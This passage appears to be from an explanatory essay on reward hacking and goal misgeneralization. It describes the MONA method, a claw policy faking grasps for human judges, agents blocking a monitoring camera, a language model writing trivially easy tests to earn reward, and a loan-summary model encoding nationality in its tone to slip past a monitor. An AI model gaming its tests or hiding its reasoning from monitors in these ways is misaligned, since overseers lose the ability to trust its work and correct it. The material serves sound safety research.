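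More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go to it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Ngo and colleagues agree that training on a wider range of tasks removes many misleading correlations, but they expect some to remain. For example, many real tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquiring them, much as it reinforced collecting keys.

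Cloning has the same weakness, as with the cloned robot policy that skilfully moved a bowl when the instruction named a plate.

The Sokoban agent is a better example of a lasting goal. Bush and colleagues describe cases where it formed suitable plans in levels with extra boxes and changed its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. But its goal, like AlphaGo's, concerns only the game. Carlsmith's argument about power also requires an agent whose model of the world covers people and how to control them. He notes that AlphaGo's model is limited to the Go board.

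### Serving the score as measured

An agent doesn't need foresight or a lasting goal to exploit a faulty reward. Ngo and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that used human feedback to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw. The policy instead learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp to the human judges.

Selection alone can produce fake grasps. Suppose that 2% of early attempts are real grasps, and another 10% only leave the claw in front of the ball, which judges mistake for a grasp half the time. Fake grasps then earn five of every seven rewards, so training reinforces them more than real ones. A policy trained by imitation might also miss the ball, but imitation wouldn't favour the misses that look like successes. Real robots face the same risk when failures are labelled as successes.

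A longer trick may need several steps that earn nothing by themselves. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such tricks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that follows. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise only

$$r_{\text{now}}(s,a) + r_{\text{approval}}(s,a)$$

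at each step. The approval term is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing its actual consequences. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

A small grid world illustrates how MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. If the honest solution takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, they earn 0.9 and 1.7 points respectively, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trick. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 for the step that blocks the camera and gets little approval for it, because the overseer sees no use for it. In the experiment, the agent trained with MONA pushed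 in one box, while agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues also had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program, rewarding it when the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivially easy. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Limiting an agent to single steps can therefore improve its real performance when the reward is faulty.

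When the reward is accurate, MONA can make an agent perform worse. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with their method, because its foresight surprised people. An overseer who took the move for a mistake would have given it little approval. Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on experts' advance judgements for the same reason. The MONA paper discusses this loss of performance but gives no win rates for a game-playing agent. A related problem appeared in its grid world as the approval became less accurate. The agent then had to optimise over more steps to finish the task at all, which made the camera trick more likely.

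A better overseer would reduce the loss in performance. The searchless chess network learned from Stockfish's ratings of individual moves and played at grandmaster level. But Stockfish rates moves by searching through their consequences, and MONA's protection depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues found that the gaming returned when they based approval on the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers.

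### How much a human prior holds back

The best reply to the argument about consequences is that many of these agents stay close to human behaviour. A KL penalty kept AlphaStar near its clone, the policy trained to imitate human players, and AlphaStar made little use of some inhuman abilities its interface allowed. Such an agent still does most things because people did them, and outcomes only adjust how often it does each one. A strategy that no person would use has a low probability under the clone, so adopting it incurs a large penalty.

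As in the one-decision game, that protection depends on the penalty's weight, $\beta$. Suppose the clone gives a trick a one-in-a-million probability, and the trick earns a reward 1 higher than the alternatives. The best policy then uses the trick 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$. Developers have reasons to weaken the penalty, since it can prevent improvement when the clone is poor. Training used no such penalty for AlphaGo's policy or for the simulated robot that learned to push a can instead of lifting it.

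A policy learned by imitating people may already involve planning. Carlsmith notes that training a sufficiently sophisticated system only to predict text could produce internal planning that its designers didn't expect. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. Keeping an agent close to human behavior therefore makes human-like actions more likely, but doesn't rule out the agent choosing actions for their effects.

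A penalty on unusual actions also doesn't measure harm, and a policy can exploit a reward through many small, ordinary-looking changes. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model left nationality out of its summaries but described the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and it based its decisions on that tone.

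In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still didn't mention nationality and encoded it in the tone instead. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before reinforcement learning, and this habit shaped what it explored. If so, the habit persisted through outcome training and made the model's use of nationality harder to see without preventing it.
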